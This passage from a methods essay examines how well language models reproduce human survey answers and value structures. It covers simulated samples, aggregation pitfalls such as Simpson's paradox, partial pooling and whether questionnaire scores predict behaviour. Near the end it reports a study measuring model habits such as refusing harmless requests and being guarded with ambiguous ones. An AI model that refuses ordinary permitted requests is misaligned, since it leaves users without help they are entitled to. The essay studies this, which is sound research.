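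Asking in the local language narrowed the shortfall in spread but did not remove it. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a good test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the measured difference between them, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. All four models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

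### When groups look too different

Caution is reasonable when forecasting an average, but a simulated sample should vary as much as real people do. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) propose judging such samples separately on how well they predict individuals' answers, whether the answers are distributed realistically, and whether the relationships that matter to the researcher are preserved. As an example, they gave four models the profiles of more than 10,000 respondents to a Eurobarometer survey on attitudes to AI and compared the generated answers with the real ones.

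They also trained conventional prediction software on the real answers. For general attitudes to AI, the best program's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.52, and their standard deviation was 48 per cent of that of the answers, close to what the rule for forecasters implies. Low spread alone therefore doesn't indicate a fault specific to language models.

On the same attitudes, the standard deviation of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers was 54 per cent of the real one, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 133 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Differences between education groups were 1.8 times their real size in GPT-4.1 mini's answers and 3.4 times in Grok's. GPT-4.1 mini therefore understated how much individual Europeans differ and overstated how much their attitudes vary with education.

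Models can exaggerate some group differences and understate others, depending on the trait that defines the groups and the subject of the questions. When the questions concerned particular uses of AI at work, such as recruitment or monitoring, all four models still exaggerated the differences between education groups, but they shrank those between age groups to between 52 and 61 per cent of their real size. Stretching all the group differences in a simulated sample would therefore correct the age differences but exaggerate the education differences further.

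### Fine-tuning, flattening and calibration

Fine-tuning can make the lack of spread much worse. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, using 20 respondents per country. The models then answered as personas specified by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The models' answers moved closer to those of real people by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

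At the same time, the personas became nearly interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues measured the average difference between the answers of two personas from different countries, as a percentage of the largest possible difference. Real people score 37.9, and the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards. On a question about attending religious services, the fine-tuned models mostly gave the most common human answer, although only 39 per cent of people choose it. Giving the most common answer is a sensible way to predict one person's answer, and a score that rewards correct predictions will favour it.

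Zhang and colleagues call the result cultural flattening, but their measure can't separate differences between countries from differences between individuals. If half the people in each of two countries say yes to a question and half say no, two people from different countries will disagree half the time, so the measure would be 50 even though both countries have the same split of answers. Some of the collapse may therefore be a loss of individual variety, and national differences may have shrunk less than the figures suggest.

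Describing personas by their values seems to make simulated survey answers more accurate. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into short descriptions. Models were given these descriptions instead of an age or occupation, then answered other World Values Survey questions. In ten countries, this mostly brought the simulated averages closer to the real ones than country labels or demographic personas did. The gains were largest in countries that are probably rare in training text, such as Ghana.

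The answers still varied too little, so the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities afterwards. If the model gives option k, with the number rₖ, a probability of pₖ, the adjusted probability is proportional to

pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

A T above 1 flattens the distribution and usually pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers choose β to restore the average. Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of 1, 4, 15, 70 and 10 per cent, with an average of 3.84. Flattening with T = 2 alone lowers the average to 3.58. With β as well, the average returns to 3.84, while the share of the top answer falls from 70 to 49 per cent and the standard deviation rises from 0.69 to 0.96. When Abels and colleagues estimated T on all the questions but one and applied it to the remaining question, the resulting spread was much closer to that of real people.

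This adjustment corrects each question separately, so it can't correct the relations between questions and may weaken them. Suppose two answers correlate at 0.6 across personas, and a researcher draws each adjusted answer independently. If random variation from these draws makes up half the variance of each new answer, the correlation falls to 0.3. The simulated population would then have the right averages and spread but a weaker value structure than before.

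### Relations among values

Some of these studies contain indirect evidence about how values and opinions relate to each other. Abels and colleagues found that descriptions of a person's values improved the models' predictions, which would be unlikely unless the models had captured something about how, for example, religious faith relates to other opinions. But Abels and colleagues checked only the average and the spread of the answers to each question, and a model can get both right while misjudging how opinions combine in individuals.

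D'Ecclesiis and colleagues examined how attitudes relate to respondents' characteristics. They ranked characteristics such as trust in institutions by how much each helps to predict an attitude, once with the real answers and once with the simulated ones. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.56 to 0.86, so a researcher using simulated data would often identify the same characteristics as important. This doesn't show how attitudes relate to each other, such as whether people who favour one use of AI also favour another, which would be the counterpart of value structure.

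Libovický compared correlations among models' answers to values-survey questions with correlations among people's answers in six countries, but the models answered without national personas. None of the studies described here extracts value factors separately for simulated members of several countries and compares them with factors extracted from real people's answers in the same countries.

A test across countries has to check for more than Schwartz's circle. People in many countries share much of that circle, and the questionnaire's wording already contains part of it, so a model could produce the same circle for every country and score well in all of them. The test also has to check whether the model reproduces countries' departures from the common pattern, which is harder. If tradition and personal security correlate at 0.5 in one country and 0.2 in another, a model that gives 0.35 for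 both gets the average right but misses the difference.

The human samples are too small to detect fine differences between countries. With 400 respondents in each country, the difference between two weak correlations has a margin of error of about 0.14. A gap of 0.3 would be well outside that margin, but a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance, so a model's failure to reproduce it would not be evidence against the model.

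## How averages hide regional and group differences

Researchers usually compare a model with a whole country, because few surveys have enough respondents to compare it with smaller groups. The result is an *aggregate summary*, one figure computed over several groups, prompts or runs. This figure can look perfect even when the model misjudges every group included in it. The correlation across a whole country can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within each of its regions.

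### Errors that cancel

Suppose a country has two regions with equal populations. On a question scored from 0 to 1, a model overestimates the average answer by 0.2 in the north and underestimates it by 0.2 in the south. Its error for the national average is (0.2 − 0.2) / 2 = 0, although it is wrong by 0.2 in each region.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a more extreme case in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. People in two equally large groups choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model swaps these probabilities between the groups. In the country as a whole, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the two distributions match exactly. Within each group, however, 60 per cent of the model's probability would have to move to the other option to match the people. This share is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences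 between two distributions.

The example is hypothetical, but errors also cancel when a model has the much more ordinary fault of giving every region the national average. Its estimates will be too low for regions above that average and too high for regions below it. Models do tend to compress the differences between societies, so a good national score is weak evidence of regional accuracy.

A small distance can also hide a missing answer. If 70, 20 and 10 per cent of a group choose three options and the model predicts 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model leaves out an answer that one person in ten gives. A high correlation between rankings can hide differences too. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, many outcomes changed rank between contexts despite a correlation of 0.96.

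### Weighting by respondent and by group

An average over respondents gives every person the same weight, so large groups dominate it. Suppose a model's answers are off by 0.05 for a group of 900 people and by 0.35 for a group of 100. The average error is 0.08 if each person counts equally and 0.20 if each group does.

Weighting groups equally makes the average error depend on how the researcher defines the groups. Splitting the large group into two halves with the same error lowers the average from 0.20 to 0.15, although neither the model nor the people have changed. The groups also must not overlap, because combining the errors for women, pensioners and Muslims into a national error would count some people three times.

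In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of average, one over comparisons and one over groups. They trained small models on people's choices between pairs of replies. Their main measure, the preference margin, is the log-probability a model assigns to the chosen reply minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. On two datasets, they broke the margins down by the choosers' education. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, some education groups had margins well above the average, while the smallest groups tended to fall below both averages.

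The pattern appeared in both datasets, but the evidence is limited. The researchers tested each model on 425 examples per dataset, so a group that supplied 2 per cent of them would account for eight or nine examples.

The Llama model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that treats all preferences as equally strong. MixDPO instead draws the strength from a distribution that it learns during training. On PRISM, a dataset with very diverse participants, MixDPO raised both kinds of average for the Pythia model, and no subgroup's margin fell.

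Imai and colleagues also measured how often each model's replies beat those of the model before preference training, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. One version of MixDPO beat DPO by about 11 and 12 percentage points on the two diverse datasets, but did 11 points worse on a third, more uniform one. The average over the three is a gain of 4 points, which describes none of them. (The gain on PRISM is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix puts it at only 5 points.)

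### How a correlation reverses

Combining groups can distort the relations between values as well as their averages. When a response table contains several groups, the covariance of two values is the sum of two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages

The same holds for the variance of each value. Suppose a country has two equally large regions. In each region, security and stimulation, which Schwartz's theory places far apart on the circle, both have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.5. People in one region average 1 point above the national mean on both values, and people in the other average 1 point below.

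| | Variance of each value | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each region | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Between the regional averages | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Whole country | 2 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

In each region, the first principal component is the contrast between security and stimulation, which accounts for 75 per cent of the variance. In the national table, the first component is their sum, which accounts for 62.5 per cent. An analyst who saw only the national table would conclude that the two values tend to rise together, although in both regions one tends to fall as the other rises.

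The correlation depends on the gap between the regions. If the regional averages lie d above and below the national mean, the correlation is (d² − 0.5) / (d² + 1), which is positive when d exceeds about 0.71. It also depends on the share of respondents from each region. If 90 per cent came from one region and the gap stayed at two points, the correlation would be −0.10. A survey team could therefore change the sign by recruiting more people in one region.

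Real regions rarely differ by two standard deviations, but smaller differences can cancel a correlation in simulated groups because their members often vary so little. If the variance within each region were 0.1 instead of 1, regional averages only 0.22 above and below the mean would cancel the negative correlation.

A regional habit of giving high ratings has the same effect as a real difference in values. Centring removes this habit only if the habit raises all ratings equally. Subtracting each region's averages from its members' answers removes any gap between regions, and in the example it restores the correlation of −0.5.

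That remedy still produces an average across regions. If the two values correlated at −0.5 in one region and +0.5 in the other, the adjusted correlation would be zero, which is wrong for both. Analysts should look at each region's correlations before combining them.

### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Simpson's paradox occurs when a relation that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. It can affect comparisons between models. Suppose researchers test how many survey answers two models predict correctly, using 1,000 respondents for each model.

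| | Urban respondents | Rural respondents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% of 200 | 30% of 800 | 36% |
| Model B | 55% of 800 | 25% of 200 | 49% |

Model A predicts answers better than the other model in both urban and rural areas, but it scores worse overall because most of its respondents were rural, and both models find rural answers harder to predict. Testing both models on the same people would avoid the problem.

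The combined figures are arithmetically correct. In the example with two regions, the correlation of +0.25 implies that a randomly chosen citizen who scores high on security will probably score high on stimulation too, because that person probably lives where people score high on both. But the correlation does not describe how people weigh one value against the other.

The *ecological fallacy* is the related mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals, immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of +0.12, but they tended to settle in states where illiteracy was low.

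### Structures of countries and structures of people

The value structure of countries can also differ from that of their inhabitants. Schwartz uses a different set of dimensions for countries than for individuals. In his older survey, people who cared more about authority tended to care less about humility, but countries with high averages on one tended to have high averages on the other. He grouped both under a country-level dimension called hierarchy, because a society organised by rank needs people who command and people who defer. Ronald Fischer and colleagues compared the two levels more systematically in 2010 and found the structures broadly similar but not identical.

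The axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map summarise differences between countries. Inglehart and his colleagues found similar axes among individuals, but individuals' answers to the questions were less closely related. Averaging alone can produce such a difference. Suppose the answers to two questions each have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 lies between countries. Suppose also that the national components correlate at 0.8 and the personal components are uncorrelated. Individuals' answers then correlate at 0.08. Averaging over 1,000 people in each country nearly eliminates the personal components and raises the correlation to 0.79.

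Researchers who use personas need to know whether they are studying individuals or countries. If a model answers once as a typical Ghanaian and once as a typical Swede, each set of answers represents a country, so the right human comparison is a table of national averages. Schwartz's circle for individuals would be the wrong standard, because a model could reproduce the differences between countries perfectly and still fail to match it.

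### Regional customs in India

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) studied how much a national label hides regional differences in India's everyday customs, which are more concrete than values. They asked five people from each of five regions 611 questions, such as what people usually give to new parents. An answer became a region's reference answer if at least four of its five people agreed on it. For gifts to new parents, the reference answer was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west.

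The dataset has 515 questions. For 383 of them, people in at least one region did not agree among themselves, so only 132 questions had a reference answer in all five regions. That answer was the same in every region for 52 of the 132 (39.4 per cent). The abstract describes this as agreement on 39.4 per cent of questions, but the percentage covers only those 132.

Some of the disagreement between regions must be due to chance. Suppose 70 per cent of people in every region would name silk as the festive fabric and 30 per cent would name cotton. Even when all five regions reached a reference answer, at least one would differ from the rest about a quarter of the time. The researchers also used a strict standard, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different customs. The observed disagreement rate is 61 per cent, so real regional differences are likely, but five people per region are too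 few to measure them well.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question named one of five Indian regions, accuracy was nearly the same for each region, at 49 to 54 per cent, counting partly correct answers as half. But in 79 multiple-choice questions about India that named no region, every model favoured the customs of the centre and north. The models chose the central answer 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected, and most chose western and eastern answers less often than expected. Similar accuracy across regions therefore doesn't show which region's customs a model will present as Indian.

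### Is there a consensus to average?

A country's average is most useful when its people roughly agree. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus analysis in the 1980s to check whether people agree. The analyst correlates respondents with one another across questions, as in Q-method, and extracts the first factor. If this factor is large, most people follow one pattern, and each person's loading shows how closely they follow it. If a country contained two equally large groups with unrelated patterns of answers, the first two factors would be about equally large, and the average answers would represent neither group.

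*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the method to World Values Survey data from ten countries, covering 12 topics. Five of the countries, including Japan and Greece, have little ethnic diversity, and the other five, including Peru and the United States, have a lot. For each country, the study compared real respondents with 60 rows of answers from ten models under six prompts.

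On corruption, the models' consensus answers matched the human ones on 80 per cent of questions in the diverse countries and 88 per cent in the others. But the first factor explained more variance among the models than among people, by 23 percentage points in the diverse countries and 12 in the others, so the models usually reproduced the typical human answer but missed much of the disagreement around it.

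On well-being, the models agreed with one another less than people did. The first factor's share of the variance, which measures this agreement, was about 30 percentage points lower for the models than for people in the less diverse countries, but only 3 points lower in the diverse ones. Averaging over all ten countries would give a gap of 17 points and hide this difference. Well-being is the only one of the 12 subjects on which the two groups of countries clearly differ in the strength of consensus after correcting for the number of tests. The groups don't clearly differ on any subject in how often the consensus answers match.

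Ethnic diversity may have little to do with the difference. The well-being questions ask how often people have gone without food, medicine or shelter. Nearly everyone can answer "never" in countries where most people are well off, and the less diverse group includes several of these, such as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. The 60 model rows also combine differences between models with differences between prompts, so agreement among them doesn't mean the same thing as agreement among 60 people.

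### Types of people within countries

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for groups that cut across national borders. They converted the World Values Survey answers of about 95,000 people into scores on Schwartz's ten values, then clustered people with similar scores into five types. These range from the "Curious Idealist" (37 per cent of respondents) to the "Dynamic Challenger" (about 10 per cent). They conclude that countries differ mainly in their mix of types.

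A national average may describe hardly anyone. If half the people in a country score +1 on stimulation and half score −1, the average is 0, just as it would be if everyone scored 0. The average also can't show which people a model resembles. Nine of the 12 closed models in the paper's main table are closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest type, although most models lie outside the human range.

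The types are probably less distinct than their names suggest. Clustering software will divide data into groups even when there are no gaps in it, and Zhang and colleagues describe the human profiles as densely connected. The descriptions are also inconsistent. The text describes the Curious Idealist as high in stimulation and self-direction, while the table lists power, universalism and conformity as its dominant values.

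### Several rankings inside one model

A single model's answers can also be a mixture. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks. One task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle that no single ranking can produce. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

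Majority preferences in a group can form a cycle even when each member ranks the options consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in voting in 1785. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model in which every answer comes from one of up to five rankings. The probability that the language model chooses item i over item j is

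Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

The sum runs over the rankings k. πₖ is the share of answers that come from ranking k, αₖ is the share of choices under that ranking made at random with equal odds, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking. σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. In most cases, the mixture predicted comparisons that were not used to fit it at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and on a task about the half-lives of atoms.

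People's answers to the moral dilemmas fit three rankings of whom to protect. The largest, which covers 59 per cent of the comparisons, puts children and pregnant women first. Another, covering 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives over them, and the rest follow a third. Gemma 4 31B's answers fit a single ranking that resembles the largest human one, while it takes the equivalent of nearly four to describe GPT-OSS 20B's.

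Comparing models by their overall rankings can hide both differences and similarities. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, but some of their component rankings disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B share similar component rankings even though their overall rankings look different. Users see one answer at a time, so a model with a stable overall ranking may give two people advice based on opposite priorities. Component rankings affect measurements of value structure the way regions do, because differences between them create correlations across runs that may not exist within any one ranking.

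A model with several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. Four of the seven models also had more than one ranking when asked which of two US cities has more inhabitants. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the largest, which looks like factual confusion. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings and that errors shared between comparisons could produce much the same pattern.

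### When the groups are small

Splitting the data into smaller groups makes each group's average less precise. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 people has a margin of error of about 0.10, and the average of 10 people has one of 0.62. Estimating correlations takes even more data. An analyst who divides a survey by region, age, gender and religion at once will find many differences that aren't real. Generating more simulated respondents doesn't help, because the number of real people surveyed limits the precision.

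*Partial pooling* is a compromise between using each group's own average and giving every group the overall one. The estimate for a group is

w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of the groups' true averages, σ² is the variance of answers within a group, and n is the number of people in the group. With τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 1, w is 0.94 for a group of 400 and 0.29 for a group of 10. If both groups' own averages are 0.5 above the overall average, the estimate for the larger group is 0.47 above it and the estimate for the smaller group is 0.14 above it.

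Partial pooling assumes that a small group probably resembles the others. If it doesn't, the method pulls the group's estimate towards the majority and hides the difference the researcher was looking for. Wu and Bodhwani recommend partial pooling as long as researchers state such assumptions. Publishing each group's own average and size beside the pooled estimate also helps.

Multilevel factor analysis of value structure estimates one set of loadings from differences within groups, pooled across all groups, and another from the group averages. The within-group loadings can be precise even if every group is small. The precision of the between-group loadings depends on the number of groups, so even the 49 cultural groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data provide only 49 observations for estimating them.

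Researchers can also report the largest error for any group, since an average can hide it. This figure tends to be too high when groups are small. If a model is equally accurate for 20 groups and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest estimated error will be 0.19 too high on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the respondents to find the group with the largest error and the other half to measure that group's error.

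Studies can also test models on questions where real groups agree. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model amplifies stereotypes if it produces differences between groups on these questions. A study that tests only controversial questions would miss this fault.

### What to show beside the average

The invented results below compare a model's answers with people's answers in a country with three regions. They show the average importance of tradition and the correlation between tradition and stimulation.

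| Region | Real respondents | Error in the average | Correlation among people | Correlation in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | +0.10 ± 0.07 | −0.40 ± 0.05 | −0.42 |
| South | 400 | −0.20 ± 0.10 | −0.35 ± 0.09 | +0.10 |
| Islands | 30 | +0.40 ± 0.36 | −0.20 ± 0.34 | −0.40 |

The model's average error over all 1,330 respondents is only +0.02 because it overrates tradition in the north and underrates it in the south. Reporting only this average would make the model look accurate and hide that it reverses the correlation between tradition and stimulation in the south. The model probably overrates tradition on the islands too, but 30 respondents are too few to tell whether it gets the correlation right there.

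Researchers should publish a table like this with every national figure and explain how they chose and weighted the groups. They should report the correlation between regional averages separately from the correlations within regions, and list any answers that real people give but the model never does. If the model answered several times or under several prompts, the table should also show how much each region's results varied across those runs and prompts, because large errors in opposite directions can average out to a small one.

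## What a recovered factor stands for

If a factor contrasting benevolence with power appeared under every paraphrase, in every deployment context and for every population, the pattern in the model's answers would be stable, but its source would still be unknown. The model may have learned how value words relate to one another, it may represent values internally in a structure much like people's, or it may tend to act on some values at the expense of others. More than one of these can be true, since a model that acts on its values must also represent them somehow. But the model's questionnaire answers would predict its choices only if they reflected a tendency to act on those values.

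### The meaning of the questions

The main evidence for the first explanation is Pellert and colleagues' finding that much of Schwartz's circle is already in the wording of the PVQ-RR. They tried five embedding models and combined the embeddings of the three portraits for each value. With the best model, the similarities among the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with the relations in human data. Squaring that correlation gives about 0.55, the 55 per cent of variance mentioned earlier.

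The embeddings even reproduced some weaknesses of the questionnaire. Humility had the lowest Cronbach's alpha of all the values, 0.46 in the embeddings and 0.47 in the human data, so people's inconsistent answers about humility may be partly due to how its three portraits are worded.

The map of the values matched the human map less closely. After Procrustes alignment, congruence was 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, so only one axis reached the usual threshold of 0.85 for fair similarity. The other four embedding models did worse. Google's scored 0.72 and 0.78, and a small model specialised in personality questionnaires scored 0.53 and 0.26. The PVQ-RR is freely available online, so it may have been in the embedding models' training data, perhaps alongside explanations of Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they gave the models no hint of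 what the study was looking for. Using portraits written after a model's training would be a better safeguard.

A chatbot can draw on the same regularities of language when it fills in the PVQ-RR. A human-like circle in its answers, with or without value anchors in the prompt, may therefore reflect only the relations it has learned between value words.

Researchers could check whether a model's structure reflects more than wording. If the model's correlations match the embeddings at 0.80, and the embeddings match people at 0.74, we would expect the model to match people at 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.59 from wording alone. A match well above 0.59 would mean that the model reproduces something about human values that the embeddings miss, though it could still have learned this from text about people.

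### Questions that hide their purpose

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested whether models recognise what a question measures by showing them an item and the definition of a value or trait, then asking whether the item measured it. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every match and reports no false ones. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40, an earlier 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and 0.83 for a Big Five inventory. It was 0.09 for replies to real users' questions, where people's ratings had linked the replies to the same values and traits.

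The researchers then rewrote the items of both questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five inventory, the intended trait explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's answers before the rewrite and 24 per cent after, and the share fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, the share explained by the intended value fell less, from 53 to 43 per cent, and three of the eight models did not follow the trend. The share expected by chance is about 9 per cent for the Big Five and 23 per cent for the PVQ-40.

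Obvious wording therefore accounts for part of the consistency, though the evidence is clearer for personality than for values. But the rewriting did not hide the values completely, since a program that compared the texts with definitions still assigned 42.5 per cent of the rewritten PVQ-40 items to the right value, down from 77.5 per cent. The drop in consistency would also mean less if people's answers to the rewritten items became equally inconsistent.

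### A map of traits inside the model

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes, offer evidence that does not depend on questionnaire answers. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared activations in one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, with people's impressions of personality. The study concerns traits such as warmth and diligence, not values.

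The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits count as similar if the same characters score high on both. For each trait, the researchers had Qwen act out both ends of the scale in ten everyday scenarios. They averaged its activations over the replies for each end and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a *trait direction*, a list of 3,584 numbers.

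The researchers correlated the model's trait directions with one another and compared the resulting table with the human one. Across 385 traits, the entries of the two tables correlated at 0.77, and still at 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms. The two largest components of the trait directions, which together explained 59 per cent of the variance, resembled the dimensions of competence and warmth that psychologists have long found in people's impressions.

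Some of the agreement may come from the method. To get clear replies, the researchers told Qwen to play characters whom the volunteers had rated near one end of the scale. If people also see cunning characters as cold, Qwen's "cunning" replies will probably be cold too, so the choice of characters could reproduce the human pattern in Qwen's results. On the same 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with characters and 0.64 when the prompt named only the trait, so much of the agreement remains without them.

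The researchers also used the trait directions to profile 256 other characters from their quoted lines. These profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the volunteers' ratings. The method failed when characters talk differently from how they behave. For example, Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and selfish, although people see him as a warm companion. The directions seem to capture how characters talk more than how they behave.

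Matching geometry does not show that the directions drive the model's choices, and Geng and colleagues describe their comparison as structural, not causal. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Runjin Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 method the study adapts, did this for a few traits, but the comparison did not include such a test for the whole set of directions.

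### Whether higher-scoring models behave accordingly

If a factor measures a disposition to act, models that score higher on it should also show more of that disposition in their work. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this on 17 models, using established scales for sexism, racism and five moral concerns, such as fairness and respect for authority.

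The scores correlated in the directions psychological theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that gave more weight to authority agreed more with "benevolent" sexism, the view that women need men's protection (0.43), and models that gave more weight to fairness agreed less with hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the usual level, so each figure is weak evidence on its own.

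But the scores did not predict behaviour. To measure sexist behaviour, the researchers had the models write reference letters and counted the gender-stereotyped words. To measure racist behaviour, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in whether they called themselves white or Black. For morality, they asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas. Across the 16 models that could follow the instructions, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to score lower on racism but treat Black users worse when recommending neighbourhoods.

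Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers safety training, while a request for a letter does not. The measurements may also be at fault. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism scale, and a score that unreliable can't predict much. In the letter task, the study counts it as stereotyping if "communal" words are more common in letters for women, but its list of these words includes "him" and "her". Since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", letters about women would contain more of the listed words even if the model had no bias.

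Contreras avoided some of these problems by writing a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Its five factors were almost identical in two halves of the runs, with a congruence of at least 0.957. But the order of the 25 models on these factors was unrelated to their order on questions written to measure the same habits in a different format, a choice of four actions. The average correlation was −0.07.

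To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Three language models rated the 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high scorer claims to do | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapt to users and engage with them | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
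| Deference | stay within the request, withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | act cautiously, refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | be original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between questionnaire scores and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and judges agreed fairly well on most factors, so the models did differ visibly in behaviour. The mismatch between questionnaire scores and ratings was clearest for guardedness, which people rated more reliably than any other factor. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers described it as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it among the more guarded models.

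Verbosity is a partial exception. Human ratings of it had a reliability of only 0.31, which caps the possible correlation at about √0.31 = 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is roughly 70 per cent of that maximum. But its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (a correlation of 0.12).

For responsiveness, the questionnaire scores agreed much better with the language-model judges' ratings than with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct the test for multiple comparisons. Still, a researcher who had checked this factor only against other language models would have thought the questionnaire measured it well.

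With only 25 models and 20 requests, this study can't rule out a moderate link between any one factor and behaviour. It shows that a factor can be internally consistent and reappear in new runs, yet still be a poor guide to behaviour. The same could be true of the first component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires, since they did not compare it with behaviour of this kind.

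### Whether a model's choices match its ranking of values

Researchers can also study one model at a time and test whether it favours in practice the values it ranks highest. This tests value priorities rather than value structure, but if a model's priorities do not carry over to its choices, there is little reason to expect that its trade-offs will.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* made this comparison for eight open models, using 520 prewritten replies to 104 real requests for advice or discussion. Earlier ratings by 681 people had shown which replies appeal to people who hold a particular value. The researchers scored each value in a model by the average log-probability the model gave to the replies associated with that value.

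The resulting rankings of Schwartz's ten values had an average correlation of only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 rankings, compared with 0.74 between the PVQ-40 and a shorter version of it. The correlation ranged from −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B, so for at least one model the questionnaire ranking was a decent guide to its probable replies.

Persona prompts produced a sharper contrast between the PVQ-40 and the probable replies. The researchers told seven of the models to answer as, for example, a man, a woman, or a left-wing or right-wing person. They compared the resulting shifts in values with real group differences in the European Social Survey, using a measure that runs from −1 for opposite shifts to +1 for identical ones. The average was 0.60 on the PVQ-40, although it was only 0.06 for the woman persona. On the probable replies, the average was −0.03, with the woman and left-wing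 personas above 0.6 and the man and right-wing personas at about −0.6 and −0.7. This pattern would appear if every persona moved the replies in roughly the same direction, because real men and women differ from the average in opposite directions.

The prewritten replies are a crude measure of values, though. When people rated them, the intended value explained only 8 per cent of the variation in ratings, against 2 per cent by chance, so a modest tendency in a model could easily go unnoticed. The model also didn't write the replies, although at least one of the five for each request was usually about as probable under the model as text it had written itself.

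In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had models choose between actions. They took 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. From these they made 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions and the PVQ-40. So did 47 Americans, though each saw just over 100 of the Reddit questions.

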